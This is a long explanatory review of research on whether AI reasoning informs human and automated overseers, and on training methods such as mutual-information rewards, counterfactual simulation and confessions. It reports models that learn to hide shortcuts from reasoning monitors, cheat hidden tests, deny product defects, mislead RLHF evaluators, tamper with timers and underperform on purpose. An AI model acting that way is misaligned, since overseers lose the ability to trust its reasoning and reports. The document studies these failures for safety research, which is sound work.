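### Explanations that help predict behavior

*Self-CTRL* judged explanations by whether they help a reader predict a model's behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the same standard to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one pair, for example, a model decides whether each of two patients has heart disease, and the patients differ in only one or two details. Another model sees the first answer and predicts the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

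> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove, so raising its accuracy from 80% to 85% would be a gain of 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This differs from Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because a model that only gave the reasons an onlooker would give shouldn't have this advantage.

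But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Most misleading explanations didn't seem to hide prejudice, however. When predicting people's incomes, for instance, models explained their use of race or sex better than their use of education and occupation.

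Li and colleagues warn against treating success at prediction or monitoring as evidence of faithfulness. They gave DeepSeek-14B questions with a false hint from an expert, then had GPT-5.4 identify which answers the hint had changed. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases, but it also had the correct answers, and a rule that checked only whether the final answer matched the hint would have done equally well. The chain of thought mentioned the expert in 73% of a related set of cases, but all seven attempts to find the part of the network responsible for the hint's effect failed, so the researchers could not tell whether the reasoning was faithful.

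In their security study, a human expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with either the expert or those labels. This is further evidence that the jury's limits were part of the problem. A developer who made the opposite mistake and blamed unfaithful reasoning might waste effort making the reasoning longer.

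Li and colleagues want researchers to state which links they have tested between the model, its reasoning, its answer and the monitor. In their example, a university is checking an AI tutor. The results above would justify using the monitor in similar cases to flag answers that a false hint had changed, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

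### What unfaithfulness costs each view

The strongest objection to the view that explanation serves oversight is that a chain of thought can be unfaithful, which makes a clean one weak evidence of good behavior. An incriminating line is still worth checking, even if the rest of the reasoning is false. A clean chain of thought is some evidence against misconduct that would require long calculation, but very little against misconduct that takes only a preference or a simple shortcut.

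The gains in problem solving remain even when the written reasoning doesn't show what drove the answer, because researchers measure them by whether the answers are right. The model that invents a dream still gets 23. But if a chain of thought only justifies an answer the model had already reached, it neither improves that answer nor helps the monitor, and the developer still pays for the text.

People who want to separate reasoning from explanation can also cite unfaithfulness as a reason not to present raw reasoning to users as an explanation. But a separate explanation can be just as false, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was, so developers would still have to test it against what the model does.

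## Do people judge AI work better when they read its reasoning?

Even if the login agent's notes are clear and true, they help human oversight only if people who read them accept good repairs and reject bad ones more reliably than people who see only the edited file. Automated monitors usually do better when they can read a model's reasoning. The evidence about people is weaker, partly because many studies measure whether readers like an explanation or trust the answer that comes with it, rather than whether they make the right decision about that answer. These three outcomes often don't occur together.

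*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users check what chatbots tell them, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. It reviews earlier experiments in which explanations could make people rely more on AI without improving the decisions people and AI made together.

### Logic problems with and without the reasoning

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Everyone had to consult an AI model at least once per problem before answering. One group saw only the model's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third group read the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer, which gave them a chance to reach their own answer first. The researchers chose the problems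 so that the AI got five of the ten right, which meant a person who copied every answer would score 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

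Both kinds of reasoning made people enjoy and trust the AI more, but neither helped them solve the problems. People who read the full reasoning did worse than the other two groups.

All three groups overestimated their scores. The full-reasoning group did so most, by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers. Both of these groups guessed they had solved about 7.9 problems, but the full-reasoning group's overestimate was larger because it solved fewer. In every group, people's guesses had almost no relationship to their actual scores.

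People who found the AI more enjoyable also overestimated themselves more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people mistake a smooth, pleasant exchange for a sign that they are doing well. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary enjoyment on its own, so the link is only a correlation. People who said they planned and monitored their own thinking also overestimated themselves more than others did.

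Participants' comments give some idea of what went wrong. About 35% of the full-reasoning group used the AI as their main source of answers, while 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. Some people found the full reasoning a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

A difference in models seriously complicates the result for full reasoning. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers took that from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, and used GPT-5 for the other two groups. The two models scored the same on these problems, but they may have made different mistakes, and gpt-oss-20b may have written less clearly. Some of the harm from full reasoning might therefore come from the choice of model. The comparison between summaries and bare answers doesn't have this problem, because both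 came from GPT-5. In that comparison, summaries increased trust but didn't improve decisions.

### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

A single score can hide whether people accept more wrong answers, which is what matters most to an overseer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted right and wrong answers separately. They showed 125 high-school graduates problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, which most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

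| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reading the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing their acceptance of wrong ones, which modestly supports the oversight view. The researchers conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures fit that conclusion for the one-sided argument, which another model wrote afterwards, but not for the full reasoning. Each acceptance figure rests on about 100 judgments, so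 the smaller differences could easily be chance, including the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted by people who saw both sides.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were right because the AI was usually wrong in those cases. Reasoning that makes no sense to the reader can therefore be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

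Reviewers also often know things that the AI doesn't. In the earlier example, the user might know about the billing program that the login agent's repair would lock out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a simple version of this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI couldn't see this rating.

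With this extra knowledge, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, while those who saw reasoning, short or long, agreed about 81.5% of the time. The personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, but by 15.0 points for those who saw the long version. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the AI's reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. Part of the difference may instead be because reasoning had already slightly improved people's decisions on the first 20 candidates, when agreeing with the AI was usually wise, which left them less room to improve on the next 20.

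The effect is also small. Reading an AI's reasoning seems to move people a few points toward agreeing with it, which helps them when the AI is better informed than they are and hurts them when it is less informed.

### Which mistakes readers catch

People notice some errors in AI explanations much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations of whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Of those whose explanation contradicted itself, 69% said yes, compared with 66% when it included an invented detail and only 39% when it skipped an important step. Since 15.5% of those who read an explanation without errors also reported one, the share who actually noticed a skipped step is probably below 39%.

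Missed omissions are a problem for oversight because unfaithful reasoning often misleads by leaving something out. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered model explanations, and the models that Park and colleagues used as readers missed them too. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the AI, so measuring only reported trust would not have revealed the effect.

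People's trust in the AI mostly tracked their agreement with the moral verdict (a correlation of 0.82). People who trusted the AI were also less likely to report an error, and the researchers suggest that agreement makes readers less critical. But it could equally be that spotting an error makes people trust the AI less, as it should.

The layout of the reasoning also matters. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the model laid out a plan and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

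The plan-first format was nevertheless the most popular. Lim and colleagues emphasize this, but it beat the ordinary steps by only 13 votes to 11. The formats differed much more in how well people found errors with them, although each person checked only one problem in each format. Similarly, Schröppel's users preferred structured steps but judged answers no better with them.

### Learning to persuade and learning to teach

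If people can like and trust explanations that don't help them, training a model on people's approval may produce more of those explanations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes this happening in question answering and programming. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards responses people are expected to approve of, and it learned to persuade human evaluators even when its answers were wrong.

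The researchers then tried rewarding the model only when it was correct. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not reward better explanations, and people who found the explanations unconvincing tended to answer that they were unsure, which is a smaller problem than being confidently wrong. Kirchner's "sneaky" prover was deliberately trained to write convincing errors, whereas in this study the errors became convincing as a side effect of ordinary training.

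These were 2024 models, and models that are better at solving problems might also be better at teaching people to solve them. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025) tested this with 118 people. Each person discussed with an AI how to solve a problem, then carried out the solution alone, so success depended on what they had learned from the discussion. People were generally better able to solve the problems after talking with models that scored higher on standard tests, but there were large exceptions.

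The general trend in that result suggests that a model's ability to explain is related to its ability to solve problems, but the exceptions suggest that it isn't just a by-product. Developers who want models to teach people well will therefore probably have to train for it. The result is weaker evidence about oversight, because someone can learn a good method from an AI and still fail to notice when the AI proposes a bad one.

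### Explanations that gave people something to check

The more promising explanations, such as the arguments on both sides in the exam study, gave readers a way to doubt the answer. *eTracer* (2026) describes a tool that links each sentence of an AI's response to passages in its sources. When the tool showed passages that contradicted a sentence alongside those that supported it, readers could see the conflict and choose not to cite the claim.

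Ordinary citations are riskier. According to experiments reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the claim. Readers have to open a source to benefit from it.

Explanations that help people may also be unpleasant to use. *Graphionale* (2026) compared ordinary written reasoning with reasoning drawn as a graph. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced misplaced trust among people who enjoy hard thinking, but they rated the graphs as less usable, less satisfying and less helpful. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would probably have dropped the graphs for these people, even though their judgment improved. People who don't enjoy hard thinking got no reliable benefit, and on visual problems the graphs made both groups worse at deciding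 when to trust the AI.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend that the AI ask users for their own answer before showing any reasoning. But the hiring study had people decide before they saw the AI's advice, and the reasoning still made them more likely to agree with it.

### Watching agents

An agent produces actions and files as well as an answer, and the user has to decide which of them to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

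The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. People recognized 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable. It is natural to read an agent's reasoning this way, but people who do so miss any error in how the agent carried out a sensible plan.

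In the last study, an improved checklist linked to the full record helped people find errors faster. Their accuracy went from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. But their confidence in results they wrongly approved rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed to this.

Programmers also miss errors in AI-written code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Although the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

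People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably reading and thinking. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

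Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary whether people could read the agent's reasoning, so their results don't show whether reading it would have helped. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives one reason to think it might. People supervising web agents couldn't see why the agent acted as it did, so they spent their attention guessing and were more likely to overlook manipulative features of the page, such as hidden terms. But they also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and more text could make that worse.

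All these tasks took minutes. For longer work, most of the evidence is descriptive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a system that picks out an agent's important decisions and gives the user evidence about each. It illustrates the system with five real research tasks but has no comparison group. None of these studies gave some people an agent's chain of thought, withheld it from others, and counted the errors each group caught over hours of work. The claim that written reasoning helps people supervise agents on long tasks therefore still rests mainly on studies of short puzzles, where reading the reasoning has raised people's trust more reliably than it has improved their judgment.

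## Can reasoning be trained to inform its readers?

Models' ordinary reasoning does little to improve people's judgment, so a developer might try training models to write something more informative. The obvious method is to reward reasoning that looks good and penalize reasoning that looks bad, but this can also train a model to omit what looks bad. If a developer penalizes the login agent whenever its notes mention the day-long credential, the agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by still using it and not mentioning it.

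### When graders see the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalizing a model in training when a monitor flags its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving but make it harder to see.

Google produced a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have taken the drop for progress. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

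Other companies have made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point.

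Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such lapses. But in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning too. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have made the affected models much harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

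Google found a large effect and OpenAI didn't, possibly because Google's penalty targeted exactly the behavior a monitor would look for. A grader that has access to the reasoning but mostly scores something else probably puts much less pressure on the reasoning. The companies also used different models and tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now all treat grading a model's reasoning during training as something to avoid. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It also urges other developers to keep reasoning transparent. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss, and Anthropic describes the cases where its models' reasoning was exposed to grading as accidental.

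Avoiding direct training on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. Mowshowitz thinks monitoring is getting harder anyway, and that indirect pressure may be one of the causes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models learned to obscure their reasoning even though graders scored only their outputs. In another experiment, a model learned to do this from documents that described a monitor, without any reward.

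### Rewarding reasoning that makes a difference

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately train models for monitorability, as they already train them for good behavior. They say monitoring is unreliable because a model learns to write whatever helps it produce a rewarded output, while a monitor uses that text for a different purpose. The text sometimes contains what the monitor needs, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

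Developers could reward the model whenever a monitor correctly judges its behavior, but earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains. The reward depends only on whether the monitor was right, so it gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. The method also requires developers to know in advance what kind of misbehavior to look for. Anwar and colleagues instead reward the model for reasoning that carries information about its output, whatever that output is.

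The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the prompt. This is how much reading the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, they have the model answer a prompt several times. Each attempt i then earns

> rᵢ = (1 ÷ |oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1 ÷ n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

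Here x is the prompt, zᵢ is the attempt's chain of thought, oᵢ is its output and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. There are n attempts, and π is the probability that the model gives an output after reading a particular prompt and chain of thought. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought, and the second measures how likely it is when that probability is averaged over all n chains, including its own. Dividing by length prevents long outputs from getting a higher reward just for being long.

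Suppose the login agent makes two attempts. In the first, it writes that it will raise the credential's lifetime, and does so. In the second, it writes that it will renew the credential, and does so. The edit that raises the lifetime has a probability of 0.9 after the first set of notes and 0.3 after the second, for an average of 0.6. The first attempt's score, before dividing by length, is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.41.

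Now suppose the agent writes fluent notes about renewing the credential before each edit. The edit that raises the lifetime is about equally likely after either set of notes, so the notes don't help a reader predict which edit is coming. The ratio is about 1, and the score is about zero.

An honest chain of thought can also score zero. If the model would give the same answer whatever it wrote, as with 2 + 2, no chain of thought can be informative in this sense, so even a true account earns no reward.

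A model could score well on average by writing very informative reasoning on some attempts and neglecting the rest. Anwar and colleagues prevent this by capping the reward, so that roughly the most informative quarter of attempts on each prompt receive the same reward. This rewards the model for improving its less informative reasoning, which a monitor is most likely to struggle with.

### A limit on private codes

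The reward has a loophole, because it doesn't require anyone else to understand the reasoning. The login agent could write "blue" before raising the lifetime and "green" before renewing the credential. Each word would predict the edit very well, but only for a reader who knew what it stood for.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training may change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They measure the change with a quantity called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

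> change = average of (new probability ÷ old probability − 1)²

The average is weighted by the model's probabilities from before this training. Suppose the old model, after reading "blue", would have chosen each edit half the time. If "blue" comes to mean raising the lifetime, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. Both differ from 1 by 0.8, so the change is 0.8², or 0.64. In their main experiment the researchers tried budgets of 0.5 and 1. A model that did this with every output would exceed the first budget but not the second, so the limit discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out.

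The model can still change which chains of thought it writes, which can make it more monitorable in two ways. The login agent might keep raising the lifetime but start admitting it, which the researchers call revelation. Or it might start writing about renewing the credential and then renew it, which they call replacement. Revelation mainly benefits the reader, while replacement also changes what the agent does and could make it better or worse at its job.

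### Shorter reasoning and what it costs

In the first experiment, Anwar and colleagues made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning harder to monitor by training it to be brief. For each question they sampled a group of responses, and if all of them were correct, they penalized the longer ones. A judge model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on Emmons and colleagues' scales for legibility and coverage. The monitorability score is the square root of legibility times coverage, so reasoning that reads well but leaves out half the work can't score highly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 200 steps of this training lowered the average score from 3.794 to 3.480.

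The researchers then applied their own training with the looser budget. They tested the result on GPQA and on two sets of questions that neither stage of training had used: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and problems from the AIME math competition.

| | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost monitorability recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |
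| Accuracy of the original model | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy after compression | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy after recovery training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

On GPQA, the model recovered more than half of the lost monitorability while giving up about a fifth of the savings from brevity. The recovery is small in absolute terms, about 0.18 of a point on a scale of 4, because the compressed reasoning was still fairly easy to monitor. Its size is also somewhat uncertain, because an appendix lists a score of 3.465 for the retrained model, slightly below the compressed model's 3.480. The two scores may come from separate rounds of grading, since the appendix also gives fairly low scores for models that were never compressed.

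Compression lowered the model's accuracy on AIME by 19 points, though Anwar and colleagues call the harm slight. Monitorability fell too, and both partly recovered after retraining, even though the retraining never rewarded correct answers. This fits the argument from necessity if the model had been cutting steps it needed. But the retrained model also wrote more, and the extra length alone might explain both improvements.

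Applying the same training to the original, uncompressed model had little effect on accuracy. With the looser budget, accuracy went from 50.4% to 49.6% on GPQA and from 77.9% to 80.8% on AIME, which had only 60 problems. These results show no sign of the legibility tax, but they also aren't convincing evidence that training an uncompressed model's reasoning to be informative helps it solve more problems.

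### Reasoning that had learned to hide

The second experiment used a more seriously damaged model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write short programs that passed a set of visible tests, and to evade a monitor of its reasoning. They ran this training three times and kept the model that cheated most. On 86.3% of attempts, it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught almost none of these attempts. The researchers then applied their method to this model, both with and without the limit on changes of meaning.

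| | Before | Retrained without the limit | Retrained with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that really solved the problem | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the model mostly stopped cheating but often wrote incorrect code, and the monitor raised many false alarms. With the limit, the model solved more than four times as many problems as before. This is a large improvement on a terrible starting point, but the model still isn't trustworthy because the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

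Anwar and colleagues tested where the improvement came from by having the old model write code from the retrained model's chains of thought. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 48.2% for the retrained model using the same chains and about 12% for the old model using its own. The old model could therefore already turn good reasoning into good code, and the training mostly changed which reasoning the model wrote, a change the researchers call replacement.

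This is the clearest case so far of one kind of training helping both the reader and the solver. But earlier training had damaged the solver by teaching it to cheat, and tying its reasoning more closely to its code seems to have restored an ability it already had. The experiment doesn't show that the method would improve a capable programmer beyond its previous best.

The third experiment involved a customer-support agent for an invented company, NovaTech. Training on synthetic documents had taught gpt-oss-120b to deny product defects it had learned about from internal reports. Further documents stated that a monitor would read its reasoning. When asked about a privacy leak in a device, the model wrote that no public advisory mentioned the leak, then denied the leak. It denied defects in 55.6% of cases when one existed, and a monitor that saw only the customer's question and the reasoning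 caught 39.5% of these denials.

After the mutual-information training, the agent denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. When asked about the same leak, the agent now wrote that internal data confirmed it, and it answered yes. Both of the researchers' routes seem to have been involved, since the agent lied less often and its remaining lies were easier to spot. However, the denial rate varied a lot between training runs and had been lower 200 steps earlier.

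Anwar and colleagues also tried the method on undamaged models. A small DeepSeek model responded to harmful requests, and a monitor read part of its reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. On the HarmBench requests, the monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Unsafe responses also became less common, which might have made prediction easier. But on SORRY-Bench, another set of requests, the model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, and the monitor's accuracy still rose from 61.3% to 66.1%.

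They had less success with Scruples, the collection of personal conflicts on which OpenAI's monitors did so badly. They used Du and colleagues' method to measure the share of chains of thought with at least one step that had a real effect on the verdict. When the prompt included a cue toward one verdict, this share rose from 24% to 32%. That difference could be chance, since there were only 100 stories, and the chains of thought had also more than doubled in length, which gave them more opportunities to contain such a step. A preference that settles the verdict before the model writes anything may be hard to bring into the text this way.

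### Training models to admit what influenced them

Mutual-information training tests whether the reasoning predicts the output that follows it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, test whether it also predicts what the model would have done if the question had been different. Mayne and colleagues used a similar test to measure explanations, but Hase and Potts use theirs to train the model.

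Most of their work uses the same kind of planted cues as the faithfulness tests. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model answers a two-choice question with the cue, writing out its reasoning, and also answers the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the predictor, reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the model answered without the cue.
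3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to be open about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten tries to produce a version from which the predictor gets the right answer.
4. The researchers train the model to imitate the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that didn't.

A model can't do well by mentioning every cue. If its reasoning says a cue affected the answer when it didn't, the predictor will wrongly predict that the answer changes. The method is also safer than rewarding reasoning that looks honest, because the researchers check the predictions against what the model actually did, so concealment isn't rewarded.

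In one of their examples, a woman ate a donut that her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The user asks whether this was wrong and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified answering no by calling the act minor, and it did not disclose that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model still answered no, but it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

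The training made the model more open about its reasoning but no less sycophantic. Hase and Potts intended this, since they don't judge which evidence a model should rely on. An overseer who reads the new reasoning learns that the answer can't be trusted, but a user who wanted a frank opinion is no better off unless someone acts on that information.

Training raised the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87% on one set of logic questions, with false alarms below 3%. Results on law and ethics questions were also good, and the training carried over to cues the model had not seen. Instructions were much less effective than training, even instructions that described exactly how the researchers would test the model's reasoning. Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort hardly helped.

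More informative reasoning doesn't always have to be longer, at least when it only needs one more sentence about a cue. When Hase and Potts skipped the rewriting and used reinforcement learning alone, the average chain of thought grew from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, it stayed about the same length, at 133 words, and the model did better on new cues.

However, the method barely worked for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A score that combines catching influenced answers with clearing uninfluenced ones rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer.

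The training also helped much less with ordinary variations of a question, such as asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. Predictions improved by about two percentage points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent rather than its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on one kind of variation didn't help with the other. A developer would probably need a wide variety of training examples to make an agent open about whatever might influence it in real work.

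Problem-solving accuracy usually changed by only a point or two, and it fell more often than it rose. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would fix this. For someone who wants better oversight without more capable agents, their result is already close to ideal, because nearly all of the benefit goes to the reader.

### Openness before temptation

A model's openness is most useful if it survives later training that rewards bad behavior. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, tested whether it does, using a method called verbalization fine-tuning. They first trained a model to acknowledge when a cue had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving wrong answers when a new kind of cue pointed to them.

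After reinforcement learning, 6% of the model's responses followed the cue without admitting it, compared with 88% without the first stage. When the model was instead trained to resist cues, the figure was 99%.

The prepared model still cheated, but it acknowledged the cue's influence in 42% of cases after the first stage and 94% after reinforcement learning. Because the rewards depended only on the answer, they seem to have strengthened both the use of the cue and the admission. A grader that also penalized the admission, as happened by accident at Google, would have pushed the model to drop it. Methods like this one therefore still depend on developers keeping later graders from seeing the reasoning.

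Hase and Potts found that their own method improved monitoring by 27 points, compared with 5 for the older method, verbalization fine-tuning. But the comparison didn't include reinforcement learning that rewards cheating, which verbalization fine-tuning was designed for.

### Confessions

A developer can also leave the chain of thought alone and train the model to write a separate text that informs the reader. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this approach, which trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut.

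The model first answers the user as usual, then receives a prompt for a confession. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it was given and assesses whether it followed each one. The confession also covers any corners it cut and anything it was unsure about. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, OpenAI judges the confession only on honesty, regardless of how good the answer was.

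The main idea is to keep the two rewards separate. Suppose the login agent raises the credential's lifetime and tells the user that it has fixed the bug properly. If one reward covered everything, the agent might lose the credit it got for passing the test by admitting the shortcut. With a separate reward, it keeps that credit and earns more by confessing. This is similar to Kokotajlo's proposal to have one model reason and another write the answer, except that OpenAI trains its model to be candid in the second text, whereas Kokotajlo expected the second model, rather than the first, to learn to please.

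OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming or disobedience. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* reports that the model confessed 74.3% of the time on average, and at least half the time in 11 of 12 sets of tests. It also gives a false-negative rate of 4.4%. This presumably counts hidden violations as a share of all responses, including the many that broke no rule, since the model did not confess about a quarter of the time. The model confessed in one case to tampering with the timer on a coding task, and in another to deliberately doing badly on math questions.

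A confession comes after the answer, so like the login agent's reply to its colleague, it may be wrong about what the model did. A model can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected, and Particle News notes that confessions may also miss failures caused by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's rules. The judge also needs a way to check whether the confession is true. This is easy when researchers have set up the temptation themselves, but much harder when an agent has spent a day on a task that nobody fully understands.

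The method shouldn't make the model better at solving problems, since the reward for a confession doesn't depend on the answer. But a developer could use confessions to find and fix flawed training tasks, which might produce a better model later. OpenAI mentions improving training as one of its aims.

Confessions may also suit human readers better than the other methods. Anwar's, Hase's and Turpin's experiments measured what models wrote or what other models could learn from it, and didn't test whether people made better decisions. In the studies of human readers, people were especially bad at noticing that an explanation had skipped an important step. A short list of the instructions an agent broke would save them from having to find such omissions themselves. But an empty list might make them less likely to notice a problem, just as the rows of green check marks seemed to make people more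 confident in wrong results.

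## Will capable agents go on needing written reasoning?

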